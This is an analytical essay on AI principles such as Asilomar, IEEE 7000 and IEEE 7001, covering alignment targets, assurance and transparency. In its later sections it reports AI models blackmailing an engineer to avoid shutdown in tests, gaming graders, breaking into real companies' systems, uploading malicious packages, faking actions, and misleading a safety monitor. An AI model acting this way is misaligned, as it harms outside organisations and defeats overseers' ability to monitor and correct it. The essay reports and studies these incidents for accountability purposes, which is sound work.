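The choice of alignment target changes what a developer has to prove. A company could show that its assistant follows users' intentions perfectly and still not meet principle 10, because some users intend to hurt people.

Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the hope of some engineers that they can solve the technical problem first and let society load in its chosen values later. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI, rewards a system for maximising a score over time. This suits utilitarianism, which also calls for maximising something, but fits poorly with rights, which rule out certain acts however high the score. The choice of training method may therefore already favour some values over others.

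Developers who have the system learn values from people's behaviour still have to decide whose behaviour to use and whether to leave out sociopaths or fundamentalists. People can also be wrong about morality, so a system that copied them accurately would copy their mistakes.

Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, which doesn't require identifying the true morality first. He considers three methods: looking for principles that different traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society; and combining people's views through something like a vote. These methods could easily produce different principles. A worldwide vote on gay rights, for example, might contradict a list of human rights. Somebody would have to choose the method, and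 people who expected to lose a vote would prefer a different one.

In 2025, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling recast alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) frames the problem around principals, the people an agent acts for. If alignment is relative to a principal, a debt-collection chatbot can be well aligned with the lender and badly aligned with the debtor, and its developer can't tell from the phrase "human values" which of them matters.

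Hammerschmidt (2025), in *Navigating the Nexus of ethical standards and moral values*, reviewed the research on how people's own morals interact with standards set from above. Such standards often adapt badly to different cultures, but systems that learn from users can draw the wrong lesson from examples. She recommends combining standards with learning from users to suit each context. She also reports the objection that alignment itself sets a minimum standard and may lag behind what people's own consciences require. Combining the two approaches is sensible, but a developer would still need to know which takes priority when a standard conflicts with a community's values.

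### IEEE 7000: turning the principle into a process

IEEE 7000, the standard on ethical concerns during design, gives companies a procedure for answering these questions themselves. It applies to all kinds of products, including AI. The working group replied to more than a thousand comments over three ballots, according to Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, and IEEE approved the seventh draft in June 2021. ISO and IEC adopted the standard in 2022.

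Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe the method in detail. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and Till Winkler was a member, so they know the standard well but are hardly neutral about it. One of their examples is an app that tracks customers inside a fashion shop aimed at older people. The process would run roughly like this:

1. The team describes how the app will work and finds out whom it affects. This includes customers and sales staff, and should include critics of the idea.
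2. The team and these stakeholders look for values by asking three questions. What good and harm would the app do if many people used it? What would it do to their characters in the long run? Which of the team's own moral rules does it affect? Where the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a question based on that.
3. The team groups the answers under core values, such as privacy and helpfulness, and fills in any gaps from the law and from philosophy.
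4. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values.
5. The team turns each value into ethical value requirements, which are specific demands on the product or the company.
6. For each requirement, the team asks what could prevent it from being met, and designs a control against each threat.
7. The team records each step in a Value Register with numbered links, so that anyone can trace a feature back to the value behind it.

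Here is how two of the values might become features. The consent requirement closely follows one in the article, but the three-minute limit and most of the other details are invented.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What customers want | Quick access to staff | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | Someone arrives within three minutes of a call | Customers can consent easily, after instantly accessible information that a layperson can understand |
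| Threat | Too few staff on Saturdays | Customers press "agree" without reading |
| Control | A rota based on the number of calls | One plain sentence, with tracking off until the customer asks for help |
| Test | Time the responses | Ask customers what they agreed to |

The first column shows why a purely technical approach would fail. A large green help button is useless if the shop has no one to send, so one requirement has to be about hiring.

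Spiekermann and Winkler warn teams not to start from existing lists of principles. One group of students who had read such a list decided that privacy was the most important issue with the tracker. Another group, which hadn't read it, went to the shop and talked to older customers. These customers cared most about getting help and were willing to share their location to get it. The study is small, but it gives some support to EAD's view that designers should investigate the particular community. Teams still consult existing guidelines and the law later, when they rank the values, and this may put privacy above helpfulness again.

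Under the standard, the values that count are therefore those of whichever stakeholders the company invites, as ranked by its executives and the stakeholders' representatives. Two of the seven ranking criteria are whether the organisation's leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities and whether the organisation can commit to them in its business mission. This arrangement is honest, because the leaders will have to bear the consequences, but it gives them a lot of influence.

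Following the process does not show that the product is aligned. The shop could complete all seven steps and still release an app that leaks customers' locations, because a control failed or nobody thought of the threat. IEEE states in its standards that they do not guarantee safety, and the international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), reproduces this notice. According to the scope statement in AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design*, the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness. An earlier article, Spiekermann and Winkler's *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), lists "the difficulty in measuring the ethicality of a system" among the method's challenges.

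The process does produce some evidence. An auditor can time how long customers wait for help, and the Value Register records what the company knew and decided. But this works because the app does only a few things. "The agent never enters another company's computers" would also be a clear requirement for an AI agent, but the developer would have to test the agent in every situation it might meet.

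### Can a developer give the assurance?

By 2026, developers could offer much more evidence than in 2017. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, and much of it is unflattering to the company.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied misbehaviour in Anthropic's earlier Claude models. In tests using fictional scenarios, researchers gave a model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Other tests gave it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

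Training the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which it behaves well reduced its rate of misconduct only to 15%. When the researchers used examples in which the model also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. However, direct training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits.

A very different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude has nothing to gain by misbehaving. The researchers got the same improvement on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model trained on these examples also did best on the broader audit. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This cut the rate of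 blackmail from 65% to 19%.

These results are encouraging for anyone trying to align a model, but they also show that success is hard to prove, because a developer can bring the failure rate on a test close to zero without improving the model's conduct much elsewhere. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An outsider who saw only the blackmail scores could not have told the two models apart. Kutasov and colleagues add that even Opus 4.5's score of 0% does not guarantee that it is safe in all situations.

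Fine-tuning data alone doesn't establish which values a model has either. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on earlier. A developer who showed an auditor only the fine-tuning stage would therefore leave out part of the explanation for the model's values.

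Real systems provided a harder test of whether alignment can be "assured". *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the real internet. In each run, a single model did about 10 to 34 hours of work, which makes it highly autonomous.

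In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records.

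Principle 10 covers goals as well as behaviour, and Anthropic had trouble establishing what Claude's goals were. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Researchers then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to make strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers also examined the models' internal activity, but this gave only weak evidence.

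The incidents also bear on the phrase "throughout their operation", because meeting that requirement depends on somebody noticing when a system goes wrong. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. The model's repeated statements that nothing was real had misled the monitor. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

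The audits before release had also given no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the testing program is designed to provoke misconduct. The two newer models also did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. They seem better aligned, but the results don't show how often any of the three models would misbehave in ordinary work.

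Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did. It thinks such recklessness is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything. The tests also ran without the safeguards on its public products. But recklessness with other people's property is still a fairly basic failure to align with human values.

Anthropic says that building tests that reliably find every failure before release is an unsolved problem. Bengio was therefore right about "assured", at least for now, since no developer can give that assurance for a leading AI model. Taken literally, principle 10 means that nobody should deploy such models as highly autonomous agents, though companies sell them for that purpose.

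Principle 10 might have affected which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. The company made two, one trained with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked, and one trained without them. Staff found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving them out a mistake that probably made the model worse. Principle 10 would have been a reason to release the version with the exercises, but only if Anthropic had known that it was better aligned, and the difference in tests at the time was small enough to be chance.

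## What does the transparency principle ask for?

Transparency principles are mostly about explaining why a system behaved badly. A developer may be able to do this afterwards even if they can't assure anyone beforehand that the system will behave well. These principles appear in more of the published sets than any other, but the one in EAD and the two in the Asilomar list differ on when an explanation is due, who should get it and what it should contain.

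### Three wordings

| | EAD, Principle 5 | Asilomar, principle 7 | Asilomar, principle 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The basis of a particular A/IS decision should always be discoverable" | If a system causes harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why" | Involvement in judicial decisions should provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority" |
| Trigger | Any decision | Harm | Any part in a judicial decision |
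| Audience | Not stated | Not stated | A competent human authority |
| Content | The basis of that decision | The reason for the harm | A satisfactory explanation |

Suppose a court uses a program to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and a judge keeps a man in custody because his score is high. Under IEEE's wording, the basis of the score should be discoverable, as it should be if a low score had led to his release. Under principle 8, the program should provide an explanation that a judge or a court's expert can check. The man has no claim to that explanation, because the principle refers to an authority and not to the person affected.

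Principle 7 applies only if the program caused harm. To show that the score was wrong and kept him in jail, his lawyer probably needs to know how the program reached it. But under the principle, that information is available to her only once she has shown the harm.

Principle 7 applies only when a system causes harm, but a developer who takes it seriously has to keep records of every run, including the millions that cause no harm. An investigator can explain a crash only if the system recorded what it was doing beforehand.

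"Discoverable" is weaker than "disclosed". A company could keep complete records, show them to no one, and still meet EAD's headline. "Possible to ascertain" leaves the same loophole. "Basis" is also vague. The basis of a loan refusal could be the applicant's income, the rule the software applied to it, the data the software learned that rule from, or the bank's decision to lend less that month. The bank could truthfully give any one of these and withhold the others.

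Of the three principles, only Principle 8 requires that someone receive an explanation. The explanation must be "satisfactory", which adds little because an official who takes little interest may be easily satisfied. It must also be "auditable", which is a stronger requirement because an auditor has to be able to compare the explanation with other evidence, so plausibility alone isn't enough.

### Hibbard's objection

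Bill Hibbard, who writes about the safety and ethics of AI, refused to sign the Asilomar Principles because they did not commit developers to telling the public what every advanced AI system is for and how it works. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called principles 7 and 8 "much too narrow".

Hibbard argued that advanced systems will do many things too complex and subtle for people to perceive. People won't ask what caused a harm they don't notice, so principle 7 will never be applied to it. He was especially worried about persuasion. Clients already pay to put messages into free internet services, and he expected the same business model to spread to talking machines that people treat as constant companions.

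Nobody can find a system's purpose by studying its decisions one at a time, because that purpose is a fact about its developer. Suppose a companion chatbot gradually steers its users towards a sponsor's politics. No single remark does noticeable damage, and the developer could explain each one honestly, for example by saying that the chatbot talked about taxes because the user had mentioned them. Such explanations would satisfy EAD's headline without mentioning the sponsor.

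Hibbard also thought openness would help with the vagueness of the other principles. People disagree about human values and about what makes a society healthy, so without transparency the public has to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles fairly.

He expected two objections. The first was that publishing the means would teach bad actors how to build dangerous AI. He replied that trade secrets can also hide misconduct by respectable companies, as when Volkswagen used software to cheat on emissions tests. He also thought that data was a bigger barrier than algorithms, and that governments could detect secret projects by their use of computing power and electricity. The second objection was that companies and countries would lose a competitive advantage, but he thought the stakes outweighed this.

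His case for disclosing purpose is much stronger than his case for disclosing means. A company can publish what it trained a chatbot to do, and who pays for it, without helping a rival build one. Full disclosure of the means would presumably include the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights can run the model without collecting data, which undermines his reply about bad actors.

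EAD covers purpose under accountability rather than transparency. It recommends a register that would list each system's intended use and reward functions.

### How IEEE 7001 made the principle testable

None of the three sentences gives an assessor anything to check. On 7 December 2016, six days before it released version 1 of EAD, IEEE authorised a project to write a transparency standard (IEEE, 2022). It approved the result, IEEE 7001, five years later and published it in March 2022. Alan Winfield, who had co-written the British robot rules, chaired the working group. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft standard and the reasoning behind it.

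The group found that every guideline and every scholar defined transparency differently, so it wrote a definition for the standard's own use. Transparency is a transfer of information to a stakeholder from an autonomous system or its designers. The information has to meet three conditions:

- It is honest.
- It is relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour.
- Its form and level of abstraction are meaningful to the stakeholder.

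"Transfer" requires more than "discoverable", since records locked in a cabinet might count as discoverable but transfer no information. "Honest" rules out false or deceptive information. A care robot that gave its owner a soothing but invented reason would not comply, however well she understood it. Because the principle mentions designers, manuals and records of design decisions count, as does anything the machine reports about itself.

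The third condition makes transparency depend on the audience. The log that an engineer needs would baffle a patient, and the patient may want explanations of things that an engineer finds obvious. The standard therefore has five groups of stakeholders:

| Group | What they need |
|---|---|
| Users | To understand what the system is doing and predict what it will do |
| The public and bystanders | To know that they are dealing with a machine, and what data it collects |
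| Safety certifiers | Evidence of how the developer checked the system |
| Accident investigators | A record of events and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The investigators' findings, and evidence of how the company manages quality and ethical risk |

Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable). Each level requires a property that is either demonstrably present or not, so an assessor never has to decide whether a company was transparent "to the extent possible".

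Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots. This is the one for users:

| Level | What users get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a plain manual |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's last action in text or speech |
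| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function |
| 5 | Not defined |

And this is the one for accident investigators:

| Level | What investigators get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements, with dates and times |
| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
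| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators to visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot whose log has no timestamps can't get past level 1, even if it records its reasons in detail. But a designer may offer users the simulation without the manual, because the levels for users are not cumulative.

The article's examples show parts of the other three scales. At level 2, certifiers get a description of the system and of how its maker validated it, and at level 3 they get a simulation. Lawyers get evidence of certified quality management at level 1, an ethical risk assessment at level 2, proof of ethical governance at level 3 and complete audit trails at level 4. For the public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would not have met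 that requirement.

The working group chose to make the levels challenge designers rather than describe good existing products. Level 1 is what a well-designed system already has or could easily add. Higher levels demand more, and some needed techniques that were still being researched in 2021, including the "why" and "what if" functions for users. This gives companies something to aim for, but it also makes a low score hard to interpret, because the developer may have been careless or nobody may yet know how to do better.

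A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a robot with a decent user manual and no other transparency would comply. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and they want companies to publish the system's level for every group. The appropriate levels depend on the harm the system could do, which the developer has to establish in a separate ethical risk assessment.

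### A worked example: the robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues assess a fictional toy called RoboTED, which connects to the internet, holds conversations, recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, and can shuffle and crawl. An earlier risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the toy or believe that it cared for them, that parents might trust it too much, and that hackers might break into it. It also found that the toy kept no log, which would make an accident almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer has since added one.

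| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that covers the risks, and an interactive online guide for parents and children |
| The public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Accident investigators | 2 | The new data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The ethical risk assessment |

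The assessment is short and easy to check, since a parent can look for the manual and an investigator can ask for the log. It also shows that if the bear frightens a child, the log will show what the bear did but not why, a gap that a general promise of transparency would hide.

The scores don't show that RoboTED is transparent enough, though. The child is its main user, but most of the explanation of its risks is in a manual for parents. The child may also forget the announcement that RoboTED is a robot after an hour of affectionate conversation. Both levels are present, so both answers are yes, but the child may be almost as likely as before to think the bear cares for them.

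In a second example, a company plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company aims for level 3 transparency for investigators and explains that it doesn't need more because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. Having to write down such reasons is probably one of the most useful parts of the process, because a hospital can disagree with them before it buys the cleaner.

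### The levels applied to an AI agent

Neither of those reasons holds for an agent built on a large language model. Suppose a company uses one to read suppliers' emails and to check and pay their invoices, and it pays the same invoice twice. The employees who work with the agent are its users, and the company's auditors investigate the double payment.

| Group and level | What the agent could offer | Present? |
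|---|---|---|
| Users, 1 | A manual on its permissions and usual behaviour | Yes, though it can't cover every situation |
| Users, 2 | A practice mode with dummy invoices | Yes, if the developer builds one |
| Users, 3 | An answer to "Why did you pay this twice?" | An answer, yes; an honest one, not shown |
| Users, 4 | An answer to "What would you do if a supplier changed its bank details?" | Yes, if its predictions hold up in practice mode |
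| Investigators, 1 | Copies of the emails and invoices it saw | Yes |
| Investigators, 2 | The time of every instruction, input and payment | Yes, with ordinary logging |
| Investigators, 3 | The same log in an open format, with the agent's plans | Yes, if the developer adopts a format |
| Investigators, 4 | The reasoning it wrote before each payment | Doubtful, since this may omit the real reasons |
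| Investigators, 5 | Software for searching and displaying the log | Only if it passes level 4 |

In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art. Now any chatbot can answer both kinds of question fluently, but it is hard to know whether its explanation is true. The agent might explain that the supplier had sent two invoice numbers. That sounds reasonable, but the agent could have inferred it from the same log that the auditors have, without any access to what made it pay.

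This is a problem for the yes-or-no test because the standard's definition requires honesty, and an assessor who asks the question can see that an answer appears but not whether it is honest. Predictions are easier to check than explanations. The assessor can send a dummy invoice with new bank details and see whether the agent does what it said it would.

In a similar argument, some members of the working group doubted whether an explanation was always better than a plain log, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors. Winfield and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can make people overconfident in a model. For example, an employee who gets a plausible answer about the double payment may stop looking for the real cause.

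### Can anyone read a model's reasons?

The closest thing an agent has to a level 4 log is its chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out, but this is becoming less useful as a record of what led to a decision. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

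The alternative is to examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it works. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to Lindsey, this has proved difficult, and over the year to December 2026 the team shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, whose team had already moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" during 2025.

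Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation matches the original, which is possible only if the description carries real information.

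When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. An investigator who had only the written reasoning would have missed them. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so a description could help the second copy but mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

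Cammarata is more optimistic about a full account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, understanding neurons is still far from understanding decisions. Winfield and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2021, when they asked whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but can't understand how the whole behaves.

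For now, EAD's headline is too strong for these models. Developers can often discover something about the basis of a decision, but they can't always do so, and they can't prove that they have found the whole basis. A developer could honestly promise to keep the evidence and report how reliable it is.

### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in. The incident is a good test of Asilomar's principle 7 because the harm was clear and several people worked hard to find out why it happened.

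According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI's initial explanation was that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. OpenAI then invited three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days on its premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another.

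METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different main motive. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended because the test was flawed. They looked for a way to fool the program that would grade them, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Most had several motives, but the main one was understanding the grader for about 60% of them and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

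OpenAI's first explanation was therefore partly right but probably missed the main reason. The agents also wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, when OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them.

METR acknowledges that this is uncertain. The transcripts were so long that AI agents did most of the reading, and the researchers had no time to check the classification of motives carefully. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it had sometimes lied. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had successfully faked. The researchers found only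 small-scale faking, but they may have missed better attempts.

| Question | What METR could establish | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents want? | Mostly information about the grader | The exact shares, and whether written reasons were the real ones |
| Did they know it was wrong? | Many wrote that it was outside their task | How many, since METR checked this in only 10 to 30 transcripts |
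| What in the test encouraged them? | Impossible tasks, and a way to contact one another | How much each contributed |
| Why were the models willing to do it? | Outside the scope of the investigation | Almost everything, including the role of training |

The last question matters most to a developer who wants to prevent another attack. "Why" in principle 7 could mean any of the four questions, so OpenAI could claim to have met the principle by answering only the first.

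The records also do surprisingly badly on the IEEE scale for investigators. They included the agents' reasons, which level 4 requires, but the transcripts that METR received lacked the times of individual actions, which level 2 requires, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. Since the levels are cumulative, a strict assessor would give these transcripts level 1. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions, so the times may well have existed somewhere, but not in the form investigators needed.

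Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the investigators relied on what the agents wrote about themselves. He searched METR's 91 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He also quotes OpenAI's statement that its system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running, and nobody was looking for the agents' plans, even though they were discoverable the whole time, as EAD's headline requires.

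METR could not examine the main model's activations or question it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and closed it to researchers. That is a sensible way to treat a dangerous model, but it removed some of the best evidence. Anthropic could replay one of its own models' break-ins with altered evidence only because it could still run the model. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. A developer could satisfy all three principles as written, and reach level 5 on the published scale for investigators, without keeping the model available to any of those investigators.

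## Do principle sets change what developers do?

The wording of a principle matters only if it changes what people do. It could change the decisions of individual developers, the practice of companies, or the contents of later standards and laws. Researchers have run an experiment on developers and scored companies against their pledges. For standards and laws, the evidence is mostly the order in which the documents appeared.

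### An experiment with a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) is the best-known test of whether principles change what developers do. It tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, serves as a basis for ethical decisions, as the ACM intends. The ACM adopted its first code of ethics for computing in 1972, before any AI principle set existed, and updated it in 2018.

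The researchers needed realistic dilemmas, but people in their pilot interviews were uncomfortable discussing their own. They therefore drew on 82 posts from a question-and-answer site for programmers and an earlier study of business students to write eleven vignettes, or short scenarios. Each had two possible actions and an "unsure" option. One resembled Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and another the case of an engineer who took Waymo's driverless-car code home and then joined Uber.

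The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. All imagined they had just joined a company as its lead developer. About half learned that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

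McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they left out the students who had hardly looked at the code. These are the answers to three of the vignettes, as percentages of each group:

| Answer | Students with code | Students without | Professionals with code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
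| Take company data home | 0% | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| Build software that cheats a test | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
| Choose the first option on collecting user data | 28% | 44% | 31% | 39% |

The code did not visibly discourage professionals from building the cheating software, and 40% of them said they would build it. The code may have affected answers about user data, since the gap runs in the same direction in both groups. But with eleven vignettes, a gap like that can easily arise by chance.

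A null result from a study of this size rules out only a large effect. By a rough calculation, the comparison among professionals could reliably detect only a shift of about 25 percentage points or more, so it would probably have missed the effect if the code had changed the minds of one in ten developers. The group without the code had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal. If both made people answer more carefully, the two groups would look alike.

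The study also measured what people said they would do after one reading. A code may help in ways a questionnaire can't capture, such as by giving an employee a reason to refuse an order. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two, including the one they were repeating, that found no effect. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the three researchers, still called maintaining a code "an admirable thing", according to NC State (2018), and said the question was now what else the profession could do.

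After the experiment, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had chosen to build the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. Students who follow such news may care more about ethics to begin with, so this doesn't prove that knowing the story changed their answers, but it suggests that teachers should try using real cases. Volkswagen's own engineers apparently didn't need a code to tell them that something was wrong, since they objected to their managers about the software, though they didn't go to the authorities.

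### What practitioners say gets in the way

Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 AI practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries about obstacles to applying ethical principles. Respondents rated a list of obstacles that the researchers had compiled from earlier literature. About 82% agreed that a lack of ethical knowledge was an obstacle, 70% agreed that missing legal frameworks were, and 69% agreed that a lack of monitoring bodies was. Lawyers were the largest single group, which may have raised agreement about the legal obstacles.

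The most popular answer, lack of knowledge, fits poorly with the ACM experiment, in which people received the relevant knowledge and answered much as before. Knowing how to apply a code may be more useful than knowing what it contains. Practitioners may also overrate lack of knowledge, a comfortable explanation because it blames nobody, and underrate the lack of checks on their work.

Interviews at three Finnish healthcare startups give some idea of what happens without such checks. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, report that the interviewers chose healthcare because they expected ethics to get more attention there. The developers recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it. One answer about accountability was "Our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". Three startups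 can't represent an industry, but the answer shows that a developer can accept the word "responsibility" and take it to mean a duty to the employer.

### Companies and the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

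OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The article elsewhere gives this average as 23%, but the companies' individual scores fit only the lower figure.) The commitment to reward outsiders who find and report flaws had the next lowest average, at 34%. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens to understand the technology.

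A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some high scores are generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated pictures and sound, partly because companies whose models make neither passed automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

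The scores don't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. Every company reported its model's capabilities, for example, but companies do that anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. OpenAI scored 83%, but it could have done so without changing its conduct. To measure the commitments' effect, researchers would need scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed.

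### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, are easier to test because each signatory agreed to publish a new document, a framework explaining how it would evaluate and manage severe risks from its models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 16 companies signed at the summit, four joined later, and 12 have published a framework. Six others had published no framework when METR compiled its list of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices.

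The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a small comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that did not. Of the nine leading companies it covers, seven signed, and all of those except Mistral and Z.ai published a framework. The two that did not sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, did not publish one. Signing may not explain this difference, because nationality predicts publication at least as well. All five publishers are American or American-owned, and none of the three Chinese companies published a framework, even though Z.ai had signed. Some companies had also been publishing such documents since September 2023, before the summit. The summit probably prompted the companies that published later, but it can't account for all twelve.

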